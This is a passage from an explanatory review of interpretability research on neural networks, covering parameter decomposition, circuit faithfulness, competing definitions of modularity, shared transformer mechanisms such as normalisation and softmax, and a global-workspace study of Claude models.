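The 2% measures how many numbers it takes to describe the subcomponents, so it does not mean that the other 98% of the weights could be zero. A subcomponent usually has a nonzero value for every weight in its matrix, as the matrix of 1.5s does, but describing it takes far fewer numbers than listing all those values. In this model, a subcomponent consists of two vectors with 1,536 to 3,840 numbers in total, so 205 subcomponents come to between 1% and 3% of 28 million.

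The reduced model is also less accurate. The table below, from *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, gives each version's prediction error, which is lower when the model assigns a higher probability to the words that come next. The last column converts the error into a share of the original model's training. A version at 27% predicts about as well as the original did after 27% of its training.

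| Version of the model | Prediction error | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents, without Δ | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant subcomponents masked at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

An error of 2.94 instead of 2.71 means the typical probability of the right token falls from about 6.7% to 5.3%. This difference matters because language models make most of their progress early in training, and the last small improvements take most of the computing. By this measure, the few subcomponents that the method marks as important leave out a good deal of what the model learned. The best comparison the researchers found was a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features. Replacing a single layer of GPT-4 with it reduced the model's performance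 to the equivalent of 10% of its training.

Adversarial masks do much more damage. With 20 steps of adjustment, the KL divergence from the original model was 0.83, and with 320 steps it was 40. So some combinations of "unimportant" subcomponents are essential to the prediction. The researchers would like the decomposition to be more robust, but not completely robust, because an adversary could combine the small amounts of noise from many unused computations into a large error even if the decomposition were correct. They are not sure how much robustness is enough.

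The method's objective rewards finding few important subcomponents, which might explain why it finds few. The researchers also assume from the start that a network uses only some of its mechanisms on each input. But the objective cannot guarantee a good result, since removing too much would increase the error. When the researchers repeated the decomposition with between half and four times as much room for subcomponents, the number in use stayed about the same, whereas giving transcoders more room led to more features. Applying the method to an untrained network of the same size would help show how much of the sparsity comes from training.

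### Six subcomponents or 150

The researchers also used the subcomponents to find circuits for single predictions. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 59%. They searched for the smallest set of subcomponents that could produce this word with all the others off, and found a set of six. Four carry information about gender from "princess" to the next position. The other two respond to "lost" and raise the probability of a pronoun. With only these six on, the probability of "her" rises to 90%.

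The circuit also works for "The lady lost". But if an adversary chooses which of the other subcomponents to switch back on, the probability of "her" drops below 0.05%. With the others all off, the circuit gives "her" a higher probability than the full model does. According to *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the six subcomponents can promote "her" but do not suppress computations that favour other words. Those computations are switched off in the small circuit, so they don't lower the probability of "her" there.

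A search that included adversarial masks kept 150 subcomponents, 25 times as many as the six kept by the other search for the same word in the same model. Even this larger circuit is incomplete, since an adversary could still reduce the probability of "her" to 44%. Oskin's smallest circuits pass a test much like the one the six subcomponents pass, which is another reason not to read those circuits as complete accounts of a prediction.

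In another example, the model has to close the bracket in "< u , v >". The strict circuit has 158 subcomponents. Three attention layers carry information about the opening bracket, and some of the subcomponents are in the output of the first of these layers. Removing those subcomponents from the intact model reduces the probability of the closing bracket from 55% to under 2%. When everything outside the circuit is off, removing them leaves the probability close to 100%. They would therefore appear unnecessary in a standard sufficiency test, although the intact model depends on them.

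The same concern applies to models whose weights are mostly zero by design. The LessWrong post *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* warns that searching for ever smaller circuits in these models may produce misleading explanations.

### Sparse factors

*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also splits weight matrices, but uses a different kind of sparsity. It approximates each matrix W as a product AB in which most entries of A and B are zero. Each column of A and the matching row of B form a unit that reads a few numbers from the input and writes to a few numbers in the output.

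"Small" therefore means something different in each method. Each of Goodfire's subcomponents can touch every weight in a matrix, but only a few subcomponents matter for any one token. Yan and colleagues use units that have few connections, but their method does not require that only a few units matter at a time. To find a circuit, they rank the units by estimated effect on a task, keep the top ones and replace the activations of the rest with averages.

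Fitting A and B takes little computing and less than 1% of the data the alternatives need. Yan and colleagues replaced one matrix at a time in GPT-2 small and several Qwen models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. On tasks such as identifying indirect objects and choosing gendered pronouns, their circuits had fewer connections than circuits from transcoders or from a modified version of Goodfire's method. They could not include the original Goodfire method in this comparison because it did not reproduce the single matrix accurately enough in their setup.

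Some of this advantage is built into the measure. A unit with no zeros in the GPT-2 matrix that Yan and colleagues replaced has 3,840 connections, so even a circuit with few such units has many connections. A test on the whole of GPT-2 small is more informative. After they replaced all 48 matrices in its layers and adjusted the nonzero values, the model predicted text about as well as one trained from the start with equally sparse weights, as in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. So a dense network can be closely approximated by one with far fewer connections, although recovering the lost accuracy took some further training.

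The circuit tests in this study do not use adversarial masks. They set all the units outside a circuit to their averages at once, so a small circuit could pass the test for the same reason that the six subcomponents behind "her" did.

### More than one right answer

A different search can give a different circuit for the same behaviour. Yan and colleagues say that their own circuits are not unique and that the units can depend on the objective, the data, the starting values and the permitted number of connections. They also cite a 2026 study by Yang Sheng and Jie Fu, which found that claims about the exact circuit can change with the cut-off for including a component, even when a coarser description stays the same. Similarly, Oskin's searches sometimes ended in two sets with no members in common.

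Faithfulness scores also depend on what replaces the ablated components' output. Wang and colleagues found that zeros gave noisy results, perhaps because later layers rely on a component's usual level of activity. If the replacement is an average, the score depends on which texts are averaged. Wang and colleagues' original sentences all repeat a name, so if they had averaged over those, the ablated heads would still have passed on the information that a name was repeated, which is part of what the circuit is supposed to work out.

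In 2024, Joseph Miller and colleagues argued in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that scores are sensitive to such choices. Yan and colleagues therefore repeated one of their own comparisons using zeros instead of averages. Their method still needed the fewest connections on all four tasks, so at least the ranking of methods did not depend on this choice.

Circuits are still not arbitrary, since random sets of components of the same size rarely work, and the account of the name movers correctly predicted which sentences would confuse the model. But the evidence better supports the claim that a set of components can do the task in a particular way than the claim that it is the part of the network that does the task.

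### Circuits with parts in common

A small circuit shows a limited kind of locality. If 200 neurons are enough to switch a verb between singular and plural while all the other neurons stay at their average values, information about grammatical number does not need to be spread over the whole network. This is evidence against the idea that every distinction is spread across nearly all the parameters.

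A small circuit can still share most of its parts with another circuit. The Goodfire team also traced the word "his" after "The prince lost" and found a strict circuit of 160 subcomponents. It includes 95 of the 150 subcomponents behind "her", at the same positions. Two sets of these sizes drawn at random from the 10,000 subcomponents in use would share only two or three. The shared subcomponents include those that respond to "lost", while those that carry information about gender differ.

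The two prompts are nearly identical, so a large overlap is unsurprising. But quite different tasks can also share parts. Some of the heads that detect the repeated "John" are induction heads, which researchers already knew from another behaviour. If a text contains "Harry Potter" and later "Harry", an induction head finds the earlier "Harry" and raises the score of "Potter". In the indirect-object task, the same heads supply the position of a name. Damaging them would probably affect both behaviours.

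A circuit thus differs from a module in that its boundary depends on the task a researcher chose, whereas a module's boundary depends on which parts interact strongly. The princess and prince circuits overlap, but they could still be built from modules, for example one for gender and one for pronouns after a verb. Testing this would require grouping the parts by their interactions across many tasks instead of tracing one task at a time.

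## Do ordinary trained networks divide into modules?

The usual training objective measures only how accurate a network's output is, so it does not directly favour modules. Whether modules form anyway depends on how one defines a module. Researchers have looked for clusters of strong connections, sets of weights that a task needs, groups of neurons with the same function, and separate sets of directions. They have found some division by each definition, but a network can be modular by one definition and not by another.

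### Clusters of connections

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, looked for modules in the weights alone. They treated each network as a graph, with a node for every neuron and an edge between connected neurons in neighbouring layers. The strength of an edge is the size of the weight, ignoring its sign. A good division puts the strong edges inside groups and leaves only weak ones between them. Their score for a division is the normalised cut, or n-cut:

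n-cut = Σ W(Xᵢ, rest) / vol(Xᵢ)

Here W(Xᵢ, rest) is the total strength of the edges that leave group Xᵢ. The volume vol(Xᵢ) is the total strength of the edges at each node, summed over all nodes in the group, so an edge inside the group counts twice.

Suppose a network has two inputs, a and b, and two neurons, c and d. The edges a–c and b–d have strength 3, and the edges a–d and b–c have strength 1. The edge strengths at each node then add up to 4.

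| Division | Calculation | n-cut |
|---|---|---|
| {a, c} and {b, d} | 2/8 + 2/8 | 0.5 |
| {a} and {b, c, d} | 4/4 + 4/12 | 1.33 |
| {a, d} and {b, c} | 6/8 + 6/8 | 1.5 |
| {a, b} and {c, d} | 8/8 + 8/8 | 2 |

The first division is best because it has the lowest score. Dividing by the volume stops a search from simply splitting off one weakly connected neuron. Scores from different papers are not always comparable. *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) halves the sum, so the best division here would score 0.25 under its definition.

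Checking every division of a real network would take too long, so Filan and colleagues used spectral clustering. This method places each neuron at a point in space so that strongly connected neurons tend to be close together, then groups nearby points. They set the number of groups to 12, so their scores can range from 0 to 12.

A network can get a low score just because its layers have a few large weights and many small ones, which makes them easier to divide than layers of equal weights, however the large weights are arranged. To control for this, Filan and colleagues shuffled the weights within each layer, usually 50 times, and compared the trained network with the shuffled versions.

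The small image classifiers were either fully connected or convolutional, a design for images. Before training, the fully connected ones scored between 10.2 and 10.4, and the convolutional ones between 10.90 and 10.95. Training lowered the score in nearly every set-up. Fully connected networks trained with dropout or with pruning, which removes most of the weights, were typically easier to divide than their shuffled versions. Pruning didn't give small convolutional networks this advantage. A mid-sized convolutional network was usually no easier to divide than its shuffled versions unless training combined dropout with pruning.

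The clearest results came from six large image classifiers that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. All six were reliably easier to divide than 99 of 100 shuffled versions. Training can evidently produce some clustering even when no objective rewards it.

Filan and colleagues tested whether clusters come from separate computations by training networks on two small pictures side by side. In one version, both pictures showed the same digit, and the network had to name it. In the other, the digits were chosen at random, and the network had to add them and give the last digit of the sum. A network can do much of the second task by processing each picture separately. Compared with networks trained on the first task, those trained on the second differed more from their shuffled versions but did not have a lower n-cut, so the support for this explanation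 of clusters is limited.

The n-cut also misses modules that lie along other directions, such as the sum and difference channels of the two-by-two matrix. None of these networks was a transformer.

### Weights that one task needs

Two tasks can pass through the same neuron but use different weights on the way in and out. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, therefore looked for modules among individual weights, some years before Csordás's study of how Llama uses its layers. Their method has four steps:

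1. Train a network on a whole task and freeze its weights.
2. Choose a subtask and give every weight a probability of being kept, starting at 0.9.
3. Adjust the probabilities so that the network does the subtask well, with a penalty for keeping weights.
4. Keep the weights whose final probability is above one half, and set the others to zero.

The resulting mask can keep or remove a weight but cannot rescale it. They used these masks to test whether a network uses different weights for different functions, and whether it uses the same weights when it performs one function in two places.

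For the first test, they trained networks to add or multiply two-digit numbers and give the last two digits of the answer. Both operations had the same inputs and outputs. The operations shared many weights in the first and last layers and fewer in between. Multiplication used 3.8 times as many weights as addition. When a feed-forward network had only the weights for one operation, it tended to perform that operation even if the input specified the other. A recurrent network, which processes its input over several steps, tended to give invalid answers, so its two operations seem to have been more intertwined.

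In the second test, the networks had to calculate a + b and c + d, with separate inputs and outputs for each sum. The networks learned two adders. A single adder could have done both sums, since the feed-forward network received only one pair of numbers at a time. When Csordás and colleagues removed all the weights that the recurrent network needed for the first sum, its accuracy on that sum fell to 2%, but it still got the second sum right every time. Removing the weights for the second sum had the opposite effect. In the feed-forward network, accuracy fell to about 20% on the targeted sum and stayed above 90% on the other.

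Neuroscientists call this pattern a double dissociation: disturbing one part harms only task A, and disturbing another harms only task B. It is stronger evidence of modularity than a single selective effect, which could arise because task A is more fragile. The networks are clearly modular by this test, but they had to learn the same operation twice, and no engineer would design them that way.

Csordás and colleagues found signs of similar duplication in a transformer that turns commands such as "jump twice" into lists of actions. They trained the model on all kinds of commands, then learned a mask from a set that left out certain combinations. If the model applied one rule for "twice" to every verb, the masked model should still have handled the missing combinations. Its accuracy on them was much lower, so some weights seem to serve particular combinations. However, the penalty might have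 removed weights that belong to a general rule but aren't needed for the commands in the smaller set. The experiment with two sums is more convincing because it tests the effect of removing the weights in a mask.

Researchers found weights in image classifiers that mattered almost exclusively for one class. Without the weights for airplanes, a network misclassified airplanes as birds and ships, which also tend to appear against a blue background.

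### Groups of neurons with the same job

In *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2023) studied T5, a dense language model with ReLU feed-forward neurons. They divided the neurons in each layer into 16 groups based on correlations between them. The grouping only labels the neurons and doesn't change how the model runs.

To find out what the groups do, they prepared 576 yes-or-no tests. Of these, 529 asked which of two senses a word had, 39 asked whether a factual statement was true, and 8 came from standard language tasks. For each test, they picked the 1% of neurons in a layer whose activity best predicted the answer, then counted the groups that contained significantly more of these neurons than expected by chance.

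| Version of T5 | Word senses | Facts | Language tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, random groups | 1.6% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Trained, random groups | 25.2% | 6.1% | 0.7% |
| Trained, correlated groups | 33.8% | 21.4% | 12.0% |

Even random groups often pass in the trained model, because the same neurons tend to do well on many tests of one kind. A group that happens to contain several of these neurons will stand out on all those tests. So only the difference between the last two rows can count as evidence for the grouping. Correlated groups passed about 1.3 times as often as random ones for word senses and about 17 times for language tasks.

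In another test, Zhang and colleagues divided each of the last four layers into 96 groups and added noise to the 10% that best predicted the answers to four language tasks. Average accuracy fell by nearly 30%, to about the level of guessing, although the disturbed groups were only about 3% of all the groups in the model. Once the share disturbed was above 6%, adding noise to groups did more harm than adding it to the same number of individually selected neurons, which suggests that the neurons in a group work together.

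This is evidence that the groups are important, but not that they are separate. Accuracy also fell on five tasks that were not used to choose the groups, and the experiment did not test any ability that should have been unaffected.

A test on Switch Transformer, a mixture-of-experts model, gave much weaker results. After fine-tuning on seven tasks, the full model averaged 73.2, compared with 74.5 when it could use only the specialised experts in its last four layers and 72.8 when it could use only other experts there. The fine-tuning may have let the remaining experts take over the work of the excluded ones.

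The groups acquired their functions early. Zhang and colleagues ranked the groups by how well they predicted each test at successive points in training. These rankings had nearly stopped changing after about 15% of the training steps, while rankings of individual neurons took until about 75%. Averaging over many neurons cannot fully explain the difference, since the rankings of random groups also settled more slowly than those of the correlated groups. But Zhang and colleagues took the grouping from the finished model, so they could not tell whether neurons had belonged to different groups earlier.

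### Modules as sets of directions

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which might suggest that a network has no modules. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, argue that this doesn't follow, because two functions can share neurons and still have separate directions. They multiply a layer's vector of activations h by a matrix Q:

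z = Qh

They then divide z into a part for function A, a part for function B and a remainder. Their three kinds of modularity differ in what Q may do:

- **Unit-level modularity:** Q only reorders the neurons, so each function must have its own.
- **Orthogonal modularity:** Q may also rotate the vector, so each function has its own directions, at right angles to those of the other.
- **Linear modularity:** Q may also stretch and skew the vector within a limit, so the directions need not be at right angles.

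Each kind of modularity implies the one before it, so a network with unit-level modularity has all three. A network can also have only linear modularity.

To test a division, Saha and colleagues run the network and apply Q at every step. They set the part for one function to zero, convert the vector back and let the network continue. They summarise the results in a double dissociation index:

index = (smaller intended drop) − (larger side effect)

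The drops are in accuracy, and a negative result counts as zero. An index near 1 means each removal destroys one function and leaves the other intact.

One experiment used ten recurrent networks with 256 neurons each. Each network received noisy evidence about motion and colour, and a signal that determined which of the two to report. The table gives the networks' average accuracy. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

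| Condition | Motion | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| Motion part removed | 50.8% | 83.6% |
| Colour part removed | 84.6% | 55.8% |
| Remainder removed | 72.4% | 72.0% |

The intended drops are 36.4 and 31.4 points, and the side effects are 3.6 and 2.6 points. The index is the smaller intended drop minus the larger side effect, 0.314 − 0.036, or about 0.28. Reordering or rotating the neurons gave an index near zero, so these networks have linear modularity but not the two stricter kinds. The last row also shows that both functions depend on the remainder, so neither is self-contained.

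In another experiment, networks learned 11 tasks at once. One task was to respond in the opposite direction to a stimulus. Another, which shares no computation with the first, was to report the stronger of two stimuli. Some networks used softplus, a smooth relative of ReLU, and others used tanh, which levels off for large positive and negative inputs.

| Activation function | Unit-level | Orthogonal | Linear |
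|---|---|---|---|
| Softplus | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Tanh | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.47 |

Earlier researchers had concluded that the tanh networks had no modular structure. The unit-level test supports this conclusion, but both looser tests find a double dissociation. The table also shows that the search for Q is imperfect. It lists a lower linear score than orthogonal score for softplus, but linear maps include all rotations, so the best linear score must be at least as high as the orthogonal one.

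Saha and colleagues also studied image models and language models, the largest language model being GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion parameters. These experiments measured retrieval, although the paper's abstract describes the results as ablations. For language, the researchers trained Q to group paraphrases in one part of the vector and sentences with the same grammar in another. They then hid one paraphrase of a sentence among 70 sentences that shared its grammar and checked how often a search using each part of the vector found it, and they also did the reverse.

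A score of 0 means that both parts find the right match equally often, and 1 means that only the intended part does. In GPT-2 XL, linear maps scored 0.95 for grammar and 0.79 for meaning, while reordering the neurons scored 0 for both. Most image models gave similar results for the content and style of pictures, but the ResNet family did not.

These scores show that one can extract information about grammar and meaning separately, but not that the model uses it separately. There was a similar gap between extraction and use in the networks that judged motion and colour. A single direction accounted for 77% of the variation in the motion evidence, yet removing it changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

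### Could the fitted map create the modules?

For a network with 256 neurons, Q contains 65,536 numbers, which might be enough freedom to produce a division that the network does not have. Saha and colleagues ran several controls:

- They replaced each fitted map with 100 random ones that stretched vectors by the same amounts. In the motion and colour networks, the average index fell from 0.26 to 0.0009.
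- They fitted new maps after shuffling the correct answers, which gave an average index of 0.01.
- They shuffled the content and style labels for an image model, and retrieval fell to chance.
- They tried to separate the exact content of an image from the digit it showed. The attempt failed, as it should, because the content determines the digit.

The method also found almost no separation between tasks that share a computation. The best linear index was only 0.05 when the task of reporting the stronger stimulus was paired with a version that added either a delay or a cue about which stimuli to compare.

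These controls make it unlikely that a flexible map would find modules in just any network. Ablation provides further evidence for the recurrent networks. Applying Q and then reversing it changes nothing on its own, so the loss of accuracy must come from setting part of the result to zero.

The controls are less conclusive for image and language models. Shuffling the labels breaks their connection to the images as well as to anything the model has learned, so this control can't rule out that content and style are already separable in the pixels or in the activations of an untrained network.

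### More modular weights, same circuits

If clusters of connections correspond to separate functions, making a network's weights more modular should also make its computation more modular. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (Siyu Zhang, 2026) tested this on DeiT-III, a transformer that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. Zhang removed 70% or 90% of the model's weights, then retrained it to recover accuracy.

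Zhang measured structural modularity by subtracting the model's n-cut from the average n-cut of shuffled copies. This gap was 0.27 in the original model, 0.54 after removing 70% of the weights and 1.03 after removing 90%. Much of the increase comes from which weights pruning set to zero. When Zhang shuffled only the surviving weights and left the zeros in place, the gap at 70% pruning fell from 0.54 to 0.33.

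To test for functional modularity, Zhang looked for a circuit behind the model's decisions about each of 100 classes, holding all nodes outside that circuit at their average activation. If pruning made the computation more modular, these circuits should become smaller or overlap less.

Pruning did not make the circuits use a smaller share of the model's nodes or overlap less. The average circuit contained 15.0% of the 74,160 nodes in the original model and between 15.6% and 15.9% in the pruned models. Nodes that appeared in nearly every circuit made up 18% of an average circuit in the original model, 18% after 70% pruning, and about 20% after 90% pruning. The circuits contained far fewer weights after pruning, but only because pruning had removed weights throughout the model.

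Retraining without pruning made the circuits larger by 0.24 percentage points, and pruning 70% of the weights added a further 0.58 points, so retraining alone doesn't explain the increase.

Zhang also tested whether the network relies on each class's circuit to recognize that class. After pruning 70% of the weights without retraining, Zhang restored only the removed weights inside one class's original circuit. Across the classes, this undid 93% of the drop in the log probability of the correct class. Restoring the same number of weights elsewhere undid at most 42%. For example, accuracy on American alligators fell from 92% to 48% after pruning and returned to 92% when Zhang restored the weights in the alligator circuit.

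The main weakness is that pruned models tolerate ablation badly. When Zhang set a random 10% of nodes to their average activations, the original model kept 76% of its accuracy, the models with 70% of their weights removed kept about half, and those with 90% removed kept almost none. This fragility could make their circuits look larger than they are. In a smaller test, Zhang replaced the averages with activations from other images. The circuits were still larger than the original model's after 70% pruning, but not clearly different in size after 90%.

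Structural modularity does not produce functional modularity, at least when the structure comes from pruning. However, the study does not test whether each cluster of connections has its own function. Photograph classes may also be poor candidates for modules, because recognising different animals requires many of the same shapes and textures. Zhang suggests that training designed to encourage modules might have a different effect.

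### When the definitions disagree

If a network's n-cut were zero, its groups would have no connections between them. If each group also had its own task, the weights, neurons and directions for each task would be separate, and all the definitions would agree. The softplus networks come closer to this than the tanh networks, since they have a double dissociation at all three of Saha and colleagues' levels.

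Ordinary networks don't divide this cleanly, so whether they count as modular can depend on the definition. A tanh network has separate directions, even though its individual units don't form modules. A pruned vision transformer has more modular weights than an unpruned one, but its circuits are no more separate.

Different measures of the same circuits can lead to different conclusions. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) compares circuits for formal tasks, such as grammar, with circuits for functional ones, such as reasoning and recalling facts. The number of shared components did not clearly separate the two kinds of task. But circuits for one kind of task did better on other tasks of that kind than on tasks of the other kind. Circuits with different components may therefore still be able to do similar work.

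### Evidence from large language models

The most direct evidence from large language models comes from Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*. They tested six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks covering language, formal reasoning such as arithmetic and code, reasoning about physical objects, and reasoning about people. In humans, each of these domains relies on a different network of brain regions.

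Each task consisted of pairs of similar inputs with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. Han and colleagues ranked the feed-forward neurons by their estimated effect on the answer and kept the top 0.1% for each task. Arora and colleagues used a similar ranking method for verb agreement. Two tasks from the same domain shared 12.9% of the neurons Han and colleagues kept, on average, compared with 3.0% for tasks from different domains.

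They then gave the top neurons for one task the activations from the alternative input and measured accuracy on every other task.

| Domain of the disturbed neurons | Drop on other tasks in the domain | Drop in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | less than 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

This is a double dissociation between domains, and it appeared in all six models. Disturbing language neurons led to grammatical errors in text whose reasoning was mostly sound, while disturbing neurons for physical reasoning led to wrong conclusions in well-formed sentences.

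Tasks in the same domain use similar words, which might partly explain why they share neurons. Han and colleagues found that similarity between the prompts did not fully account for the overlap. Wording also seems insufficient because GPT-2, which could not do the reasoning tasks, separated language from everything else but not the three kinds of reasoning from each other.

Han and colleagues found a division among the neurons that determine which answer the model gives, but this does not yet show that the whole model divides into four modules. Tasks from different domains share at least 30 times as many neurons as chance would produce, since two random sets containing 0.1% of the neurons would share 0.1% of their members or less. As in the study of verb agreement, the method also does not count neurons that behave identically for both inputs in a pair, such as one that registers that the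 next token must be a number.

Other researchers have looked for groups of neurons without choosing the tasks beforehand. *Discovering Decoupled Functional Modules in Large Language Models* (2026) divides a model's neurons into a fixed number of modules and labels each one using the texts that activate it most. With 10 modules, one covers programming and another covers writing. With 20, programming is split among several more specialised modules, and writing is split into creative, formal and professional writing. The number of modules is therefore partly the researchers' choice. The labels also reflect when neurons are active, which may differ from what the model needs them for.

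*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) adds tests of whether small groups of neurons are necessary and sufficient for a behaviour. Its method found thousands of groups in Llama 3.1 8B, for behaviours including grammatical agreement, copying and arithmetic. On new prompts, groups of at most 128 neurons passed both tests in at least one layer 10.3% of the time. In the remaining cases, the method found no such group, though larger groups or groups spread over several layers might still pass.

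## What do all of a transformer's computations share?

A network whose neurons specialise by domain can still use some mechanisms in every domain. In a transformer, all the heads and neurons add their outputs to one residual stream, normalisation makes the effect of each number in that stream depend on the others, and the final probability of each token depends on the scores of all the other tokens in the vocabulary. Some activity also appears on almost every input. These mechanisms are a better reason to call the computation global than the number of parameters is, because they let parts of the network affect one another.

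### A channel of limited width

GPT-3 has 12,288 attention channels and 49,152 neurons in each of its 96 layers, or about 5.9 million components in total. All of them write to residual vectors of 12,288 numbers, so there are 480 components for each number in the vector. They can't all write in perpendicular directions, so one component can interfere with another.

Suppose one component writes along the direction (1, 0) and another along (0.6, 0.8). A later neuron has input weights (1, 0), which match the first component's direction. If the first component writes nothing and the second writes 5 times its direction, the residual vector is (3, 4) and the neuron's input is 3. The neuron would respond the same way if the first component had written 3 times its direction and the second had written nothing.

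Such interference can last because a layer can only add to the residual stream, not overwrite it, as Made of Bugs points out. To remove (3, 4), a later component would have to add (−3, −4).

The residual stream allows a component to affect any later one, but the trained weights determine which ones it does affect. For example, a component that writes the vector (3, 4) has no effect on a neuron with input weights (0.8, −0.6), because 0.8 × 3 − 0.6 × 4 = 0.

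### Normalisation

Normalisation couples the numbers in the residual vector more directly. Before each attention or feed-forward stage, the network makes a rescaled copy of the vector for that stage to read. Llama and many other models divide every number by the vector's root mean square:

xᵢ / √((x₁² + … + xₙ²) / n)

They then multiply each result by a scale factor from training. GPT-3 also subtracts the average of the numbers before rescaling.

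For (3, 4), the squares average 12.5, and the square root of that is about 3.54. Dividing by it gives (0.85, 1.13). If another component raises the second number from 4 to 8, the root mean square becomes 6.04 and the result is (0.50, 1.32). The first number in the result falls from 0.85 to 0.50 even though the first input is still 3, so a neuron that reads only that number gets a weaker signal.

The effect is tiny when no single number dominates. If all 12,288 numbers in GPT-3's residual vector had size 1, doubling one of them would shrink the others by about 0.01%. Raising one to 1,000 instead would shrink the others to about 0.11.

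Normalisation also carries very little information between components. It rescales the whole vector without changing its direction, so a component can only strengthen or weaken all the others together through it. It can still distort an ablation experiment, because removing a large vector may make everything that remains larger after rescaling, which can hide part of the damage.

### Competition between tokens

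The network computes each token's score separately. The tokens affect one another only in the last step of the forward pass, when a formula known as softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = e^(sᵢ) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + … + e^(s_V))

Here sᵢ is the score of token i, and V is the size of the vocabulary. If three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%. If a component raises the third score to 2, the probabilities become 42%, 16% and 42%. The first two tokens each lose more than a third of their probability, although their scores have not changed.

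Any component that changes the score of one likely token therefore changes the probability of every token. This is one reason a prediction is found to depend on more of the network when a test compares whole distributions, as Kervadec and colleagues' test did, than when it checks only the preferred token. But under softmax, the ratio between two tokens' probabilities changes only if at least one of their scores does. In the example, the first token is 2.7 times as likely as the second before and after the change.

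Normalisation and softmax together also let a neuron make the model less certain of any prediction without favouring a particular token. Suppose the final vector has three numbers. After rescaling, the first is token A's score, the second is token B's, and the third is unused. The vector (2, 1, 0) gives A a probability of 68%. If a neuron changes the third number to 4, rescaling brings the two scores closer together, and A's probability falls to 59%. In 2024, Alessandro Stolfo and colleagues described neurons of this kind in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*.

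### Parts that are always active

A few numbers in the residual stream are enormous on almost every text. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, a 2024 study by Mingjie Sun and colleagues, found some up to 100,000 times larger than typical values. These large values appear at a few fixed places in the vector, mainly at the first token, and hardly vary with the input. Setting a handful of them to zero ruined Llama 2's predictions, but setting them to their averages made almost no difference.

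These numbers are global in the sense that every prediction depends on them. But they carry almost no information about the text, since a constant works just as well in their place. They do not mix information about syntax with information about dragons, and a network could have them and still divide into modules.

The large values also attract attention. In 2023, Guangxuan Xiao and colleagues reported that many attention heads attend mostly to the first token, even when it is irrelevant. They attribute this to softmax, which attention also uses. Softmax makes a head's proportions add up to one, so the head must attend to something even when nothing in the text is useful. The first token is available from every later position, and its value vector tends to be small, so attending to it adds little to the residual stream.

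Xiao and colleagues noticed the effect when they deleted the oldest stored keys and values to save memory. Predictions collapsed once they deleted the first token's entries, and recovered when they kept those of the first four tokens. Replacing those four tokens with line breaks worked nearly as well, which suggests that the tokens matter for their position, not their meaning.

Sparse autoencoders also learn features that are active on a large share of tokens, although their training penalises frequent activity. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) examined these features in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*. Many came in pairs that point in opposite directions. An autoencoder's features usually cannot be negative, so it needs two of them to describe a single direction along which the residual vector can go either way. One or the other may be active almost all the time.

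The researchers tested whether these features were accidents of training by removing the directions they cover from the residual vectors and training new autoencoders on the rest. If the training method alone created dense features, new ones should have appeared, but few did. The experiment shows that the features reflect something in the residual stream, but it does not measure how the language model would perform without them.

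Some of the dense features track position in the text, some affect how certain the model is, and others mark parts of speech or promote words beginning with a particular letter. Most predictions need this kind of information. The dense features may partly explain Oskin's finding that a fixed linear map predicts much of what a layer adds to the residual stream.

### A workspace for concepts

Besides shared infrastructure, a model might also have a shared store of ideas, where one part of the network can leave a result for many others to use. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude models have something like this.

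The comparison comes from a theory of consciousness that the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s. It describes the brain as a collection of specialised processors, such as those for vision or movement, that work in parallel and largely in isolation. A small amount of information at a time enters a global workspace, which broadcasts it to all the processors. For the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache, writing in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), being conscious of something just means that it has entered this workspace. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) contrasts adjusting one's posture, which happens unnoticed, with planning a shopping trip, which a person can describe and think through. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether a language model has experiences.

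They started from one property of the workspace in humans, which is that people can put its contents into words. Their method, the Jacobian lens, looks for directions in the residual stream that make a model more likely to say a given word, either immediately or later:

1. Choose a layer l and calculate how a tiny change to the residual vector there would change the final residual vector, at the same position and at later ones.
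2. Average the results over many positions in 1,000 texts. This gives a matrix J_l.
3. Multiply the output table by J_l. The result has one row for each token in the vocabulary, and each row is a direction in the residual stream at layer l.

A direction might promote "spider" in one text by accident, so averaging over many texts makes it more likely that the direction represents the concept. At any one position, only about 25 of the directions are active beyond what chance would produce. Gurnee and colleagues call the combinations of a few such directions the J-space. Its content is recognisable from about a third of the way through the network until shortly before the end, where it switches to the word the model is about to write.

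### Swapping one concept for another

The researchers tested whether the model uses these directions by swapping two of them and leaving the rest of the vector unchanged. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8. The direction for "spider" is active in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the question nor the answer. When they swapped it with the direction for "ant", the answer became 6. On 50 questions with a hidden step like this, the swap produced the intended answer 70% of the time.

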